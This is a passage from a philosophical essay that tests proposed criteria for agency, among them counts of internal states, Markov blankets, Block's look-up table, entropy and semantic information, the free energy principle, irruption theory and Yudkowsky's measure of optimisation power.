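The size of a thermostat's internal state depends on its design. A thermostat that switches at exactly 20°C responds only to the present temperature, so it has one group, or log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Many thermostats instead turn the heating on below one limit, such as 19°C, and off above another, such as 21°C. At 20°C, the heating is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. This thermostat has two groups, or 1 bit, because it records which limit the room last crossed.

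The repaired count limits memory, since a system with *N* distinguishable states can store at most log₂ *N* bits about its past. A bird that remembers which of its twelve neighbours have trespassed on its territory needs at least 12 bits, because any combination of them might have trespassed. A count can therefore show that a system has too few states to do certain things.

But a high count doesn't show that a system does anything. A bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 states that persist, differ reliably and determine which turns will open it. That is almost 10 bits, but the thermostat, with 1 bit, is a better candidate for an agent because the lock does nothing until someone turns it. A hard disk is similarly passive, though it holds trillions of bits.

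A system with a low count can still do interesting things. The chess program described earlier keeps no memory of previous games and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If we treat the position on the board as its input, it has 0 bits of internal state between moves, like the simpler thermostat. It passes through many states while it calculates a move, but none of them carries over to the next move.

### Boundaries and interiors

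Before we can count a system's internal states, we have to decide what is inside it. If a shopkeeper writes down what her customers owe, does the ledger belong to her memory or to her surroundings? Some theorists answer such questions with a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket, a concept due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let μ stand for the internal variables, η for the external ones and *b* for those on the boundary. Then *b* is a Markov blanket if

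*p*(μ, η | *b*) = *p*(μ | *b*) × *p*(η | *b*).

Once we know the state of a system's boundary, we learn nothing more about the inside by finding out about the outside, and vice versa. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives two examples of such boundaries. Sensory receptors and muscles separate a brain from the world, and a membrane and protein filaments separate the inside of a bacillus from its surroundings. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* divides the boundary into sensory states, which the internal states do not cause, and active states, which the external states do not cause.

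A Markov blanket seems to rule out the memory that the counting criterion requires. If only the present state of a woman's senses connected her brain with the room, closing her eyes would make her forget everything she had just seen. Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Markov Blankets*, reply that the inside and outside need to be independent, given the boundary, only at steady state, when the system has settled down and its starting point no longer matters. They simulated a system with one internal, one external and one boundary variable. Before it reached steady state, the internal and external variables became dependent in a way that the boundary's current state did not account for, and this dependence then faded. On this account, a memory lasts only until the system has settled down again. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic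 Physics Discovery*, avoid the problem by requiring independence given the boundary's whole history, not just its present state.

### Rocks, gases and black holes

owencb's *Decomposing Agency* (2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, prompted a discussion in which one commenter used Markov blankets to explain why neither a rock nor a gas is an agent. If you press on a rock, the atoms at the surface push the next ones, and so on, until the whole rock moves. Its middle carries no information that its surface lacks, so the rock is all boundary. If you slice off the surface, you find more rock, whereas a cell that loses its membrane usually dies. A gas has the opposite problem. It has a huge number of internal states, but it disperses when you push your hand into it, so it is all interior. A living organism has both a boundary that lasts and an interior that can do something different from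 the boundary.

The claim about the rock is true of pushes but not of heat. After a day in the sun, the middle of a boulder stays warm after its surface has cooled, so it retains a little information about the afternoon that the surface has lost. The boulder therefore has an interior, though that interior does little except lose heat. The claim about the gas has a similar exception, because gas in a steel cylinder has both a lasting boundary and a vast interior.

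The commenter can exclude the cylinder by also requiring an agent to maintain its own boundary when the environment disturbs it. Computer programs are poor agents by this standard, since people do much of the work of protecting them. But maintaining a boundary is different from having a large internal state. It is also doubtful that every agent must maintain its boundary without help. A patient on a ventilator depends on other people and machines to stay alive, but she can still write a note to her daughter.

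*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, another forum post, suggests limits on how much information an agent exchanges with its surroundings. A lower limit would exclude rocks, which the post describes as too independent to be interesting, and an upper limit would exclude random noise. The post presents these limits as unsatisfactory. One problem is that they could admit a telephone exchange, which takes in and sends out information all day. A reader disputed the post's remark that rocks have unusually robust boundaries, arguing that a hammer blow can destroy a rock, while a person may be injured but survive. This example illustrates the body's ability to heal more than its resistance to damage.

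In the LessWrong discussion, a second commenter tests definitions of agency by asking whether they count a black hole as an agent. A black hole has a lasting boundary, the event horizon, which nothing inside can escape, and its interior differs from its surface more than a rock's does. On the standard calculation, a black hole with the mass of the Sun has about 10⁷⁷ bits of microstates, so it scores extremely high on a raw count of microstates.

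The first commenter replied, admitting that this was speculation, that a black hole might be an agent in the way that the whole universe might be, with all its actions taking place inside it. This accepts the counterexample and stretches the word "agent" to fit. There is a better reply. According to general relativity, a black hole that has settled down affects its surroundings only through its mass, spin and electric charge. Two black holes that agree in these respects behave alike, whatever fell into them, so nearly all of those bits make no difference to what the black hole does next. (Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off very faint radiation, and physicists have long argued over whether it carries information about what fell in.)

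*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) classifies things using the free energy principle, a theory that treats anything that persists as if it were making inferences about its surroundings. Inert things have a boundary, called a Markov blanket, but no active states, so their interior can't influence the outside. A black hole seems to fit this description. At the other extreme are "strange" things, whose active states affect their interior only through their senses, as when someone finds out where her hand has gone by seeing and feeling it. Friston and his colleagues attribute apparent agency only to strange things, so even on their theory a Markov blanket isn't enough for agency.

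Blankets are also very easy to find. Beck and Ramstead say that a blanket shows only that we could divide a system in a certain way. They wrote an algorithm that looks for blankets in moving systems and tried it on a simulation of Newton's cradle, the toy in which five hanging balls knock against each other. Most often, the algorithm labelled the swinging balls as the object and the nearly still ones as its environment. Its second most common labelling had the still balls as the boundary and the ball swinging on one side as the object. In a simulation of a burning fuse, it labelled the flame as the object, though it sometimes labelled the burnt part instead.

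Beck and Ramstead choose among the enormous number of possible blankets by preferring the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They add that the chosen labels have no special metaphysical significance. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021) makes a related distinction between blankets as a tool for statistical modelling and blankets as real boundaries between an organism and its environment. Treating them as real boundaries requires premises that the mathematics does not supply.

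### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

Gunnar Zarncke, who runs a German non-profit that researches AI alignment, wants to find agents without deciding in advance where to look. According to *Gunnar Zarncke* (Foresight Institute), one aim of his project, Unsupervised Agent Discovery, is to give regulators a way to detect agents that doesn't rely on what their designers say. Given thousands of unlabeled columns of numbers recorded from a simulated world, his program tries to work out which columns belong to the same agent.

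It relies on mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures in bits how much learning the value of *X* reduces our uncertainty about *Y*. If the two are independent, it is zero. The program works as follows:

1. It drops the variables that show too little activity.
2. It sorts the rest into *N* clusters, putting variables that share a lot of information together.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket. Given the cluster's present state, its next internal state should share almost no information with the next state of everything outside it. The program tolerates a small amount, ε, because all real boundaries leak.
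4. If the clusters fail the test, it reduces *N* and tries again.
5. It classifies the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal.

Zarncke also proposes a measure of memory, though he has not yet built it into the program. For an internal variable *m* and a delay *k*, he calculates

Δₘ(*k*) = *I*(*m*ₜ₋ₖ ; *I*ₜ₊₁ | *S*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *I*ₜ∖{*m*}).

Here *S*, *A* and *I* are the sensory, active and internal variables, and *I*ₜ∖{*m*} is all the present internal variables except *m*. The formula measures how much the value of *m* some time ago helps us predict the system's next internal state once we know everything else about its present state. Suppose someone in a lift pressed the button for the fifth floor ten seconds ago. The lift is now passing the second floor, and its position and motor are as they would be if it were going to the eighth. Knowing the stored request still helps us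 predict what comes next, so the request counts as memory.

This is close to a measurable version of the repaired count, because it detects states that persist and make a difference. But it can count states that aren't memory. The temperature of the oil in the lift's machinery hardly changes in ten seconds, so its earlier value predicts its next value very well, even if the lift never uses it. Zarncke warns about such slowly changing variables. The formula can also leave out real memory. The thermostat with two limits records the past only in the position of its switch, which we can tell from whether the heating is on. Since the formula treats the present output as known, the earlier position adds nothing, and the thermostat scores zero.

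Zarncke tested the program on simple simulated agents that share an environment, and he reports several failures. When agents interact or share resources, the program soon merges them into one, because they are no longer independent enough to pass the boundary test. It also merges agents that behave identically, so it treats solar panels in different places as a single agent if they respond to sunlight in the same way. This surprised him at first, but he came to think it made sense.

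The first kind of merger is more troubling. Two people playing tennis respond to each other constantly, yet each is more clearly an agent than the pair is. A criterion that finds agents only when they don't interact would miss much of what agents do. It is also unclear whether the program should have found an agent in the solar panels at all. It looks for clusters with boundaries, and we need something more to tell which clusters act.

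The method also has practical problems. The program needs a lot of data, and it tends to misclassify variables that rarely change, so Zarncke adjusted his simulated agents to avoid rare changes. An unrecorded common cause can make the program misplace a boundary. Nobody can record all of a person's internal variables. An AI agent might run on several computers at once and depend on human operators, which would make its boundary hard to find. Zarncke does not claim that the method can yet find agents in real-world data.

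Hallgren, in *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, proposes dividing a system at its bottlenecks, where the links of mutual information are weakest. This might keep the tennis players apart if each player's variables share much more information with each other than with the opponent's. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering agents*, use causal experiments to test whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A solar panel would go on producing current whatever the current was used for, while a tennis player would change her shots if the net were higher. This difference is a reason to treat the player, but not the panel, as an agent, and it doesn't depend on how many internal states either has.

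### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that anything able to keep up a sensible conversation must be intelligent. He described a machine that has an enormous store of information and seems to do nothing intelligent with it.

Block imagines a large team of programmers listing the finitely many conversations that can be typed in an hour and in which one side's remarks are sensible. They might base those remarks on what his Aunt Bertha would say. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one and types its next sentence. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

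If we count everything the machine stores, its internal state is far larger than any human being's. Suppose a person chooses from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of twenty turns. There are then 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, and the machine needs a stored reply for each. That is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

The repaired count gives a very different answer. The stored list never changes, so only the machine's place in it varies, and that depends on the conversation so far. Specifying one of 10⁶⁰ conversations takes at most about 200 bits. This doesn't help the criterion, because any count based only on how a system would respond to each sequence of inputs must give the same number for the table as for Aunt Bertha herself, considered just as a source of typed replies for that hour.

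Block thinks the machine lacks a certain richness of processing, which may involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits that he can't say much more about it. (Integrated information theory also looks beyond behaviour to how a system's parts act on one another, but it is a theory of consciousness, not of intelligence.) His argument allows for intelligent machines. If programmers gave a machine the ability to learn and solve problems, he says, the intelligence it displayed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though we owe it partly to our parents.

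The table may still be an agent. Block compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. But the radio's replies come from someone who hears your question, whereas the table's programmers finished their work before you asked anything. The table therefore produces its own replies in a way that the radio does not, which makes it an agent in the minimal sense. It also senses its input and responds to it, so it is an agent in the sense used in artificial intelligence. Block's example counts against the claim that a large internal state is enough for intelligence, and presumably for intentional agency, but not against the claim that it is enough for agency in these weaker senses.

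Nobody could build Block's table, but he needs it only to be possible in principle, since he is asking what intelligence is. Still, the fact that it can't be built suggests that the criterion is partly backwards. A system that can reply sensibly in vastly more conversations than it could store must be working out its replies somehow, not looking them up. A language model's stored numbers would fit on a few hard disks, so it is not Block's table. It stores little compared with how much it can do, and that counts in its favour here.

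### Can a system with a short description be an agent?

Some people defend a minimum size for agents by appealing to the length of a system's description. They argue that if a very short description covers everything a system does, we gain little by adding that it has aims, so the system cannot have much agency. The thermostat seems to support this. "It turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C" is about as short as "it is trying to keep the room at about 20°C", and the first description is more informative.

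We can make the argument precise by measuring a system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour. But a short program can behave in ways that nobody could work out from reading it. A few pages of code could contain the rules of chess and make a computer search every line of play to the end, then choose a move that guarantees the best possible result. No computer could finish that search from the opening position in any reasonable time. If we met a machine that somehow gave the program's answers, the code would be useless for predicting its next move. But knowing its aim, we could still predict that it would win from any position where it could force a win.

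So the argument works only for systems whose short descriptions are also quick to use. A long description doesn't make a system an agent either. Listing the position and speed of every molecule in a litre of air would take an enormous number of bits, and attributing an aim to the air wouldn't shorten the list.

The same chess player could also be a table that lists the best move for each of the roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions. The table would be too large to build, while the code would fit in a pamphlet, but both would play the same moves. Neither would need to store anything between moves.

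## Does low entropy relative to the surroundings make a system an agent?

A bacterium keeps its molecules in a very particular arrangement, and if it stopped, they would soon mix with the water around it. Some people think this order makes something an agent, however many or few states it can be in. Entropy measures order without mentioning humans. But "low entropy relative to the surroundings" can mean three things:

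- Order inside: the system is more ordered than its surroundings.
- Order outside: the system makes its surroundings more ordered.
- Unpredictability: knowing the surroundings tells us less about what the system will do than it would about a passive object.

A snowflake is more ordered than the damp air it forms in. But it doesn't make the air more ordered, and anyone who knows the wind can predict roughly where it will drift.

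### Measuring disorder

Claude Shannon published the standard formula for entropy in 1948. If a system is in state *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

If all *N* states are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *N*, which is the system's size in bits. Otherwise it is lower. For example, the bicycle lock with 1,000 settings has an entropy of 0 if we know that its owner always leaves it at 000.

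Physicists measure thermodynamic entropy in joules per kelvin. If the states in Shannon's formula are complete microscopic arrangements, the thermodynamic entropy is *S* = *k* ln 2 × *H*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the states are coarser, we also have to add the entropy within each one (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018, *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*). A light switch that is equally likely to be on or off has 1 bit of entropy from its position, but the jiggling of its atoms contributes vastly more.

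The entropy we calculate therefore depends on coarse-graining, or which fine-grained states our description groups together. The choice of description can even change which of two systems has lower entropy. Suppose a woman lays eight coins in a box, all heads up, without looking at their dates. She then tosses eight more onto a table, all minted in 1999. If we describe the coins by which face is up, the box has 0 bits of entropy and the table has 8. If we describe them by date, the table has 0 bits, and the box has 40 if each of its coins could equally well come from any of 32 years.

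Physicists usually describe things by temperature, pressure and composition, so nobody disputes that ice has less entropy than the same amount of liquid water. There is no comparable agreement about how to describe a company and its market. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, considers the extreme case of a description that specifies every particle in the universe. The entropy is then zero and remains zero, because the basic laws of physics are reversible. (It is a further question whether agency is unreal if it depends on a description.)

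### How living things stay ordered

A cup of tea cools to room temperature, but a living body doesn't. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained that an organism stays ordered by taking in ordered matter, such as food, and giving off heat and waste. The organism's entropy stays low, while the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least enough to compensate.

An organism has to be in a very unusual state to be alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms makes a living cell. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Bayesian mechanics* that organisms obey this law exceptionally well, and that Schrödinger knew this, although people sometimes take him to mean that life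 resists it.

Schrödinger was describing life, and his description fits an oak tree as well as a fox. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman asked more directly what a physical system must be like "to be able to act on its own behalf". In a short statement published by Edge, he suggests that it must be able to replicate and carry out a thermodynamic work cycle, though he says he isn't sure.

A work cycle uses a flow of energy to do work and then returns the system to its starting condition, so it can do the work again. In a steam engine, hot steam pushes a piston out, and the piston comes back as the steam escapes or cools. An explosion also does work, but it leaves nothing that could repeat the process. A cell uses some of the energy it captures to rebuild the molecules that capture energy.

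Neither of Kauffman's conditions seems quite right. Mules are almost always sterile, but they still act. He could say that a mule's cells replicate, but a mule whose cells had all stopped dividing could still kick. If we drop replication, a steam engine qualifies, and the laws of thermodynamics don't explain why it doesn't run on its own behalf.

### Eight starting points and one goal

Samengo connects entropy with agency through goals. A self-driving car can start anywhere in a city, meet any sort of traffic and still end up in the same car park. Many starting states lead to one or a few final states, so the entropy of the car's position falls. She argues that, conversely, whenever the entropy of an open system falls, we can call the states it ends up in its goal. We have to check that the system reaches them from many starting points, because a car that makes a single trip may just be following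 a fixed route.

The laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where the car started can't vanish and must go somewhere outside whatever we are calling the agent. Samengo illustrates this with James Clerk Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. If we leave the demon out of the system, the entropy of the gas has fallen, and Samengo thinks it is fairly accurate, if uncanny, to say that the gas wants to shrink. If we include the demon, the entropy hasn't changed, because the demon's memory records where the molecules came from.

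The demon will eventually have to clear its memory, which costs energy. According to a result known as Landauer's principle, anything that lowers a system's entropy by *n* bits while in contact with surroundings at temperature *T* must release at least *n* × *kT* ln 2 of heat. (Samengo gives the cost as *kT* per bit, which leaves out the factor of about 0.69.)

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, and then returns to its dock. If we consider only its location, its entropy falls from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 1 = 0. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, the minimum heat is

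3 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

This is roughly a tenth of the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its main energy carrier. Even an ideal vacuum cleaner would have to give off at least this much heat, and a real one gives off enormously more.

Suppose we replace the robot with a ball and release it from one of eight equally likely points on the rim of a bowl. It rolls back and forth and settles at the bottom, so it also loses 3 bits. A 10-gram ball that falls 10 centimetres gives off about 0.01 joules of heat, about a billion billion times the minimum. If we nudge the ball up the side, it rolls back. By Samengo's criterion, we can say that its goal is to reach the bottom.

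Samengo would allow this, since she thinks any local fall in entropy is enough to let an observer attribute agency. But she adds that observers do so only when they can't see where the order comes from, or when it would be too hard to track. We can see that the shape of the bowl brings the ball to the bottom, while few people could say how the robot finds its dock. This may well explain why we talk about the two differently. But it is a difference in how easily we can explain them, and entropy falls by the same 3 bits in both.

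### Ice, refrigerators and hurricanes

Low entropy relative to the surroundings is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency. Ice on a pond has less entropy per gram than the water beneath it, but it isn't an agent. Some bacteria live in thin veins of liquid water inside glaciers. Because a bacterium is mostly liquid water, it has more entropy per gram than the ice around it, but nobody would say that it stops being an agent when it moves from a pond to a glacier.

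If we required distance from equilibrium instead of order, we would exclude ice floating in water at 0°C, which is in equilibrium with the water, and include living cells, which are not in equilibrium with their surroundings. But we would also include a charged battery in a drawer, which does nothing until someone connects it.

A refrigerator creates order outside itself if we count the milk as part of its surroundings. It moves heat from the milk into the kitchen, which lowers the entropy of the milk and raises that of the kitchen by more. A refrigerator without a thermostat, which ran all the time and responded to nothing, would do the same. Many agents also leave their surroundings less ordered. A toddler who tips a box of blocks onto the floor has acted just as much as the parent who puts them back.

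Hurricanes are harder to exclude. A hurricane is far from equilibrium, because energy flows through it from the warm sea to the cold upper air. It stays organised by exporting entropy, much as Schrödinger said organisms do. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may lack information about its surroundings that would help it last.

### Scrambling what a system knows

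Kolchinsky and Wolpert had already proposed a test for such information. They imagine scrambling the connection between a system's state and the state of its surroundings, then checking whether the system persists less well. They call the information that affects how well the system persists semantic information.

Information about their surroundings does much more to keep birds alive than to keep rocks or hurricanes intact. Some birds hide food and remember where. If we moved each of these birds to a random forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and it would be more likely to die within a year. If we moved rocks from one field to another, they would crumble no faster. Moving hurricanes around the summertime Caribbean would make little difference to them over the next hour, provided they still had warm water below and cool air above.

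To make this precise, let *X* be the system's state and *Y* the state of its surroundings. At the start, they have a joint probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*). Complete scrambling replaces it with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), in which each bird's memory and each pattern of hiding places are as common as before but no longer go together. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well the system persists by its viability, which they define as the negative of its entropy at some later time τ. The value of the information is then

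Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled).

This value can be negative. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would do better if we scrambled its information.

Scrambling only part of the information shows how much of it matters. Suppose an animal's food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the animal knows which. It also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. We could scramble all 1,000 without harming it, so it has only 1 bit of semantic information out of 1,001. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second measure for information that a system acquires over time, as a bacterium does when it senses which way to swim.

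*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies this idea to a simulated forager that looks for food with a sensor. Adding a little noise to the sensor did not shorten the forager's expected life, but adding more noise beyond a certain threshold did. Bartlett and colleagues report that others have found similar thresholds in Daisyworld, a model of an imaginary planet whose daisies help regulate its temperature, and in networks of coupled oscillators. The measure therefore works on very different systems, but it is unclear whether all of them are agents.

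Kolchinsky and Wolpert tentatively suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. This clearly improves on low entropy alone, because it separates birds from ice and doesn't mention minds. But the results depend on several of the scientist's choices.

One problem is how to measure viability. A bird frozen solid can have less entropy than a live one, so if we measured viability by negative entropy, freezing to death could count as a success. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge the related problem that a system could keep its entropy low without remaining the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They mention that we could instead use the probability that the system is in a state in which it can maintain itself. But then we would have to specify those states, which nobody can yet do even for *E. coli*.

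We also have to choose which surroundings to include. Hurricanes did well in the test because they moved only between places with warm water. If we had included dry land, where there are normally no hurricanes, many would have ended up there and soon weakened. Under the test, hurricanes might then have counted as having information about where the warm water is.

The test also measures only whether information helps the system persist, and agents do many other things. When a woman runs into a burning house because she knows her child is upstairs, that knowledge makes her less likely to survive. Its value by this measure is negative, like that of the mutant bacterium's information, but her agency is unimpaired. A chess program's information about the board doesn't keep the program running. Some of that information could still count as semantic over a longer period if people delete programs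 that play badly, but it would be odd if the program became an agent because its owners might delete it.

### The free energy principle

The free energy principle also starts from the fact that anything that lasts stays within a limited range of states. A healthy person's temperature is nearly always close to 37°C, so a reading of 30°C would be very surprising. The surprisal of a state with probability *p* is −ln *p*, so less probable states have higher surprisal. Entropy is average surprisal, so a system that avoids surprising states keeps its entropy low.

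It is usually impractical to calculate surprisal directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what the system senses. The principle therefore uses a quantity that is easier to calculate, variational free energy:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*.

Here *s* is what the system senses, and *D* measures how far the probabilities encoded by its internal states are from the correct probabilities for the outside world, given *s*. *D* is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal. A system can lower its free energy by improving its estimates or by changing what it senses. If a woman feels colder than she expected, she can revise her estimate of the room's temperature or put on a coat.

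Under the free energy principle, any system with the right kind of boundary, called a Markov blanket, behaves as if it were minimising free energy. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) attribute such a boundary to every living system. Ramstead and colleagues stress that the "beliefs" in this theory are only probability distributions, not beliefs in the everyday sense.

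Many critics complain that the principle applies to too many things. *Toward an Embodied, Embedded Predictive Processing Account* points out that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam gradually synchronize. According to the principle, each clock then infers the other's state. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, an invented critic says that if everything from bacteria to candle flames is making inferences, no observation could count against the theory.

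Ramstead and colleagues accept that the principle covers stones and is "vacuously true" of all sorts of things, and they regard this as an advantage. In their view, the same laws of physics apply to living and non-living systems, so anyone who wants a principled distinction between the two is committed to something like a vital force.

If the free energy principle is true of stones, then satisfying it can't be what makes something an agent, though its generality may make it useful for modelling many kinds of system. The difference between agents and stones could still have an ordinary physical explanation. The same laws apply to aeroplanes and stones, but engineers can explain why only aeroplanes fly without supposing that they contain a special force.

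Other critics think the principle covers too little. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) gave counterexamples to a central step in the principle's original version. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* examined a later version and found that, among the simple linear systems it considered, only a very narrow class had the statistical structure the principle needs. If these critics are right, we can't assume without checking that the principle applies to a stone or a brain.

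Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle, does not treat everything it covers as the same kind of agent. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) distinguish between systems that minimise free energy only from moment to moment and systems that also minimise the free energy they expect in the future. The second kind needs a model of what would happen if it acted in different ways. They conclude that people can have goals in this sense but the weather cannot.

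This answer is sensible and doesn't require consciousness or a human mind, but it replaces low entropy with the ability to compare possible actions as the test for agency. A bacterium that keeps its entropy low without a model for comparing actions would not have goals of this kind, while a chess program might, since it compares the positions its moves would lead to.

### Agency as unpredictability

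Rod Swenson, who studies the thermodynamics of living things, says that they "behave arbitrarily with respect to their local potentials", meaning that they don't simply follow the nearest slope or flow of energy. A loose stone on a hillside goes wherever the slope takes it, but a deer may climb the same hill because it remembers a spring on the other side. Someone who knew only the surroundings would therefore predict the stone's movements better than the deer's.

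We can measure this by the entropy of the system's next action *A* given its surroundings *E*. If *M* is the system's internal state, this entropy has two parts:

*H*(*A* | *E*) = *I*(*A*; *M* | *E*) + *H*(*A* | *E*, *M*).

The first part is the uncertainty we could remove by looking inside the system, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain. If we knew what the deer remembered and how thirsty it was, we could predict its route much better. A radioactive atom is also unpredictable from its surroundings, but on the standard view we couldn't predict when it will decay even by looking inside it. Total unpredictability doesn't distinguish the deer from the atom, so it is a poor test of agency.

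Even the first part isn't enough for more than minimal agency. What a wind-up toy car does next depends partly on how tightly someone has wound its spring, which we can't tell by examining the floor it stands on. This suggests that its activity has a source inside it, which is roughly what minimal agency requires.

Irruption theory concerns the second part. It predicts that agency will appear as unpredictability that remains however much we know about the body. Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, bases it on three axioms:

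1. An agent's motivations, as such, make a difference to the physical processes behind its behaviour.
2. It is impossible to measure how they do so.
3. Those physical processes do not fully determine the behaviour.

Froese infers that the more motivated an activity is, the less its physical basis determines it. He calls the resulting bursts of unpredictability irruptions and proposes to measure them by entropy. On his account, the body amplifies tiny irruptions and responds to them in ways that suit the situation, so people don't act at random. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* notes that the axioms come close to libertarianism about free will.

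In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami defend this approach with what they call the participation criterion. Under this criterion, we must in principle be able to use measurement to distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't. They add that the difference must not consist in physical processes that already have a sufficient explanation of their own.

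Froese and colleagues argue that two rival theories fail this test. One is Swenson's, which holds that systems take the available paths that increase entropy fastest. Froese and colleagues object that this gives every system the same universal tendency as its goal, so having a goal explains nothing further about an organism. Swenson's theory is also hard to reconcile with organisms that slow their energy use, such as hibernating bears.

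The other theory is Terrence Deacon's model of a simple chemical system, the autogen. An autogen consists of molecules that speed up one another's production and a shell that forms around them. The shell stops the reactions before they use up their ingredients. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and a new shell can form. Deacon regards this process as directed at an end. Froese and colleagues reply that chemistry already explains everything the autogen does, and that the autogen becomes inert when left to itself.

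The criterion is reasonable if it means only that having a goal must make a detectable difference. A thermostat set to 21°C keeps a room measurably warmer than one set to 18°C. The further demand that ordinary physical processes must not account for the difference is much harder to justify. A key's shape affects whether it opens a lock, even though the key's atoms do all the pushing. Someone who thinks an animal's goals are part of how its body is organised can likewise say that those goals affect what the animal does, even though physical processes produce all its movements.

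For evidence, Froese cites findings that brain activity has less entropy in dreamless sleep than in waking life, and more under psychedelic drugs. *The entropic brain today* describes a study in which 28 healthy volunteers took 25 milligrams of psilocybin. The entropy of their brain activity peaked about two hours later, when the drug's subjective effects were also strongest, while a 1-milligram dose had no such effect. These findings concern consciousness. If the entropy of brain activity also measured agency, people would be more fully agents on a high dose of psilocybin than when sober.

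Froese also cites evidence that brain activity becomes more varied when people have to track more features in a task. His theory predicts this, but we would also expect it if the brain were simply doing more. *Irruption and Absorption* predicts more specifically that action adds differences to physical processes in the body while perception absorbs them. Even if experimenters found this pattern, they would still have to show that some of the variation had no physical cause, and such variation would look the same as variation with a physical cause that nobody had measured.

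## Does selective action make a system an agent?

A system can be selective in its actions, in the outcomes it produces, or in both. A woman who buys one of ten million lottery tickets takes one of ten million possible actions, but her choice doesn't affect which number comes up. A funnel sends every marble to the same hole wherever we drop it in, but the funnel doesn't seem to choose anything. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) distinguishes the two kinds of selectivity by describing a system in terms of a set of actions, a set of outcomes and the probability of each outcome given each action.

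Measuring selectivity by counting how few actions a system takes gives odd results. A stopped clock would be very selective, because it shows only one of the 720 times that a working clock shows in twelve hours. But it shows that time whatever happens, and selecting seems to require that a system would do something else in other circumstances. Minimal agents don't have to meet this requirement. A heart, for example, is a minimal agent even though it has hardly any alternatives to beating.

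### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a measure of how narrow a target a system hits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We first rank the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. If there are *N* outcomes, all equally likely by chance, and *n* of them are at least as good as the one the system reaches, its optimisation power in bits is

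log₂(*N* / *n*).

Suppose a woman could rent any of 1,024 flats and gets her fourth choice. Four flats, including hers, are at least as good as the one she gets, so she scores log₂(1,024 / 4) = log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If she had picked at random, she would have had one chance in 256 of doing as well.

If we divide the inside of a bowl into 1,024 places and rank lower places above higher ones, a ball that rolls to the lowest place scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, because no other place ranks as high. The ball scores 2 bits more than the woman, although she compared flats and the ball just rolled. Producing a narrow range of outcomes is therefore not enough for agency.

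Yudkowsky does not think we should credit everything with preferences. If a coin always lands heads, he says, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. Attributing preferences becomes useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can still predict where it will end up, as with the perfect chess player described earlier.

The same is true of some balls. If we drop one into a funnel studded with pegs, we can't predict how it will bounce, but we know it will come out at the bottom. Yudkowsky deals with this case by also requiring that no better description makes talk of optimisation unnecessary. "Gravity pulls it down" is just as short as "it wants to get down", and it explains more. This condition is reasonable, but it excludes the ball by comparing explanations, without using the number of bits.

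The score is also a poor guide to how hard something is to achieve. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a machine that has to print ten million binary digits in which neighbouring digits are always the same. Only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Printing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song scores less, because many more strings qualify, but it is much harder. Someone replied that the first task looks easy only because we can see a short program for it. That may be so, but a machine jammed on zero would also succeed, without recognising that such a program exists.

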